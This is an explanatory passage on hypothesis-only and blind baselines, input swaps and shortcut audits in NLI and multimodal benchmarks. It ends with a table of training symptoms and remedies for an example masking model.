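Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) call judging a hypothesis without its premise a "degenerate solution" in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. A model that they trained only on hypotheses got 69.0% right on the data set SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It clearly beat that baseline on six of the ten data sets they tried. SNLI's crowd workers had to write a hypothesis for each label, and certain words they used indicated the label. For example, "sleeping" was common in contradictions.

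Goyal and colleagues found that, on questions about photographs, a model given only the questions scored 48.2%, while the best model also given the photographs scored 60.4%.

A high blind score proves that the data allow a shortcut, but only a test on the model trained with the full input can show whether it uses that shortcut. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this by editing premises so that the answer suggested by the hypothesis alone became wrong. Models trained on both texts could still use the premise. Elazar and colleagues found the same in reading comprehension. Blind models beat a simple baseline by 32 to 71 points, yet models with the full input changed more than 95% of their answers after a swap. On MNLI, where blind models also did well, the full models were much less sensitive to swaps.

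*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses such a test on models that judge where an AI agent made a mistake. The researchers move a suspicious cue to another place in the agent's record and leave the mistake where it is, so any change in the verdict must come from moving the cue.

A low blind score doesn't prove that the data are clean. Feng and colleagues built examples with one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis. A with B meant that the premise implied the hypothesis, and A with F meant a contradiction. Neither word alone identified the label, so every blind baseline failed. But a model that saw both words could get a perfect score without understanding either text.

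A milder version occurs in real data. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only model's accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%. For example, premises about children at a camera often describe them as smiling, so the noun "camera" with a hypothesis about crying usually meant a contradiction.

### Benchmarks that models pass without the picture

Recent audits have applied these tests to the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text answered 66.7% of questions correctly on AI2D, which is about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which requires expert knowledge. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images.

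That ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with four answer options, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. If we subtract the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, it kept 45%. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

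Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on a chest X-ray benchmark. It outperformed all the leading models with access to the X-rays and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had trained on more than 570,000 questions of the same kind, so the result is evidence of patterns in the questions more than of weaknesses in the models and radiologists it outperformed.

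In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend that designers look for patterns that let a model answer without visual input before releasing a benchmark. They train a text-only model on four fifths of the test questions, score it on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until every question has a score. On VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in rooms, this training raised the text-only score by 17.9 points. The answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench is 2.

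Testing an untrained model can miss this. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and on MMStar, the untrained text-only model scored about 25%, close to chance. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, training hardly changed the score, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. That score probably comes from general knowledge, which rebalancing the answers would not affect.

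Chance can also make a picture look unnecessary. In the MMStar audit, Degtiarev and colleagues found that the combined accuracy of three models was the same with and without the picture on 20.2% of the questions. When they shuffled the results without the picture among the questions, 17.0% still matched, so chance doesn't account for the remaining 3.2 percentage points. On more than half of the matching questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the picture.

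Repeating the blind test helps separate luck from real shortcuts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. In three blind attempts at each task, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times.

The same caution applies to filtering out questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without it, which left 23% to 26% of three benchmarks. But with four options per question, three models guessing independently would eliminate 58% of the questions even if every question required its image. Brown and colleagues therefore compared their filter with random removal. Removing 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written rules widened the gap between a trained model's scores with and without vision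 from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

If a task has several relevant inputs, removing all of them at once can miss a shortcut that uses only one. *ASTERISM* (2026) audited 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 benchmarks. The text alone was enough to answer only 3.0% of them, but a single image was enough for another 21.2%. On those questions, a model could ignore all the other images and still answer correctly.

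### Tasks that require the input

Some test sets can't be solved without the relevant input. *Yin and Yang* (2015) pairs two similar scenes with the same yes-or-no question, whose answer is "yes" for one scene and "no" for the other. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the scenes gives the same answer twice and scores zero, while one that guesses at random for each scene scores 25% on average.

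Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs and questions of all kinds. For each question, they asked people to choose a similar photograph that gave the question a different answer. The best model beat a question-only model by 12 points on the original data, and by 16 points when they trained and tested both models on the paired data.

People found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, partly because some things, such as a banana that isn't yellow, are hard to find. The questions the method does cover may therefore be unrepresentative of those the model will get in use.

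Average scores can hide how a learner does on the tasks that require the relevant input. In the robot tests by Fang and colleagues, for example, only the group of tasks that shared a single scene required the instruction. Scores on such tasks need to be reported separately.

### From test results to remedies

The developer of the invented masker should start with the objective, since a closed mask scores as well as the trained one. The objective may also explain why shuffling the support sets didn't change the masker's decisions, because a masker that rejects nearly everything may do so whatever the support set shows. Suppose the developer switches to balanced accuracy, and the masker now keeps 80% of the relevant pictures and 20% of the distractors. If shuffling the support sets still changes nothing, the training tasks don't require them, perhaps because some animals are targets much more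 often than others. A blind masker that also reached 80% balanced accuracy would support this explanation. The developer could then fix the tasks by making every animal a target and a distractor equally often.

| Observation | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A closed mask, random mask or constant answer rivals a partly trained mask | The objective rewards ignoring the input | Balance the two types of item, lower the charge for keeping items or set a coverage target |
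| Coverage of relevant items is low, but a restart from an open mask scores better | Training got stuck | Start with the mask half open and train the predictor before the mask can close |
| The effective number of examples falls towards 1 | The weights change too fast for the model to keep up | Lower the learning rate of the weights |
| Coverage is good, but swapping the support set changes nothing | The model can solve its training tasks from memory | Renumber classes or shift labels at random in each task, or limit what the weights can store |
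| The left-out items predict the answer almost as well as the kept ones | The mask sends a private code, or the input repeats itself | Add a complement predictor, and check the kept items by hand |
| Answers stay the same with blank and swapped pictures | The text was enough to score well in training | Train on pairs of pictures with different answers, or reward dependence on the picture, as Gao and colleagues do |
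| Removing the input changes the answers, but swapping it doesn't | The blank input disrupts the model | Rely on the swap |
| A blind baseline scores well, but swaps change the model's answers | The data allow a shortcut that the model doesn't fully rely on | Repair the test questions before retraining the model |
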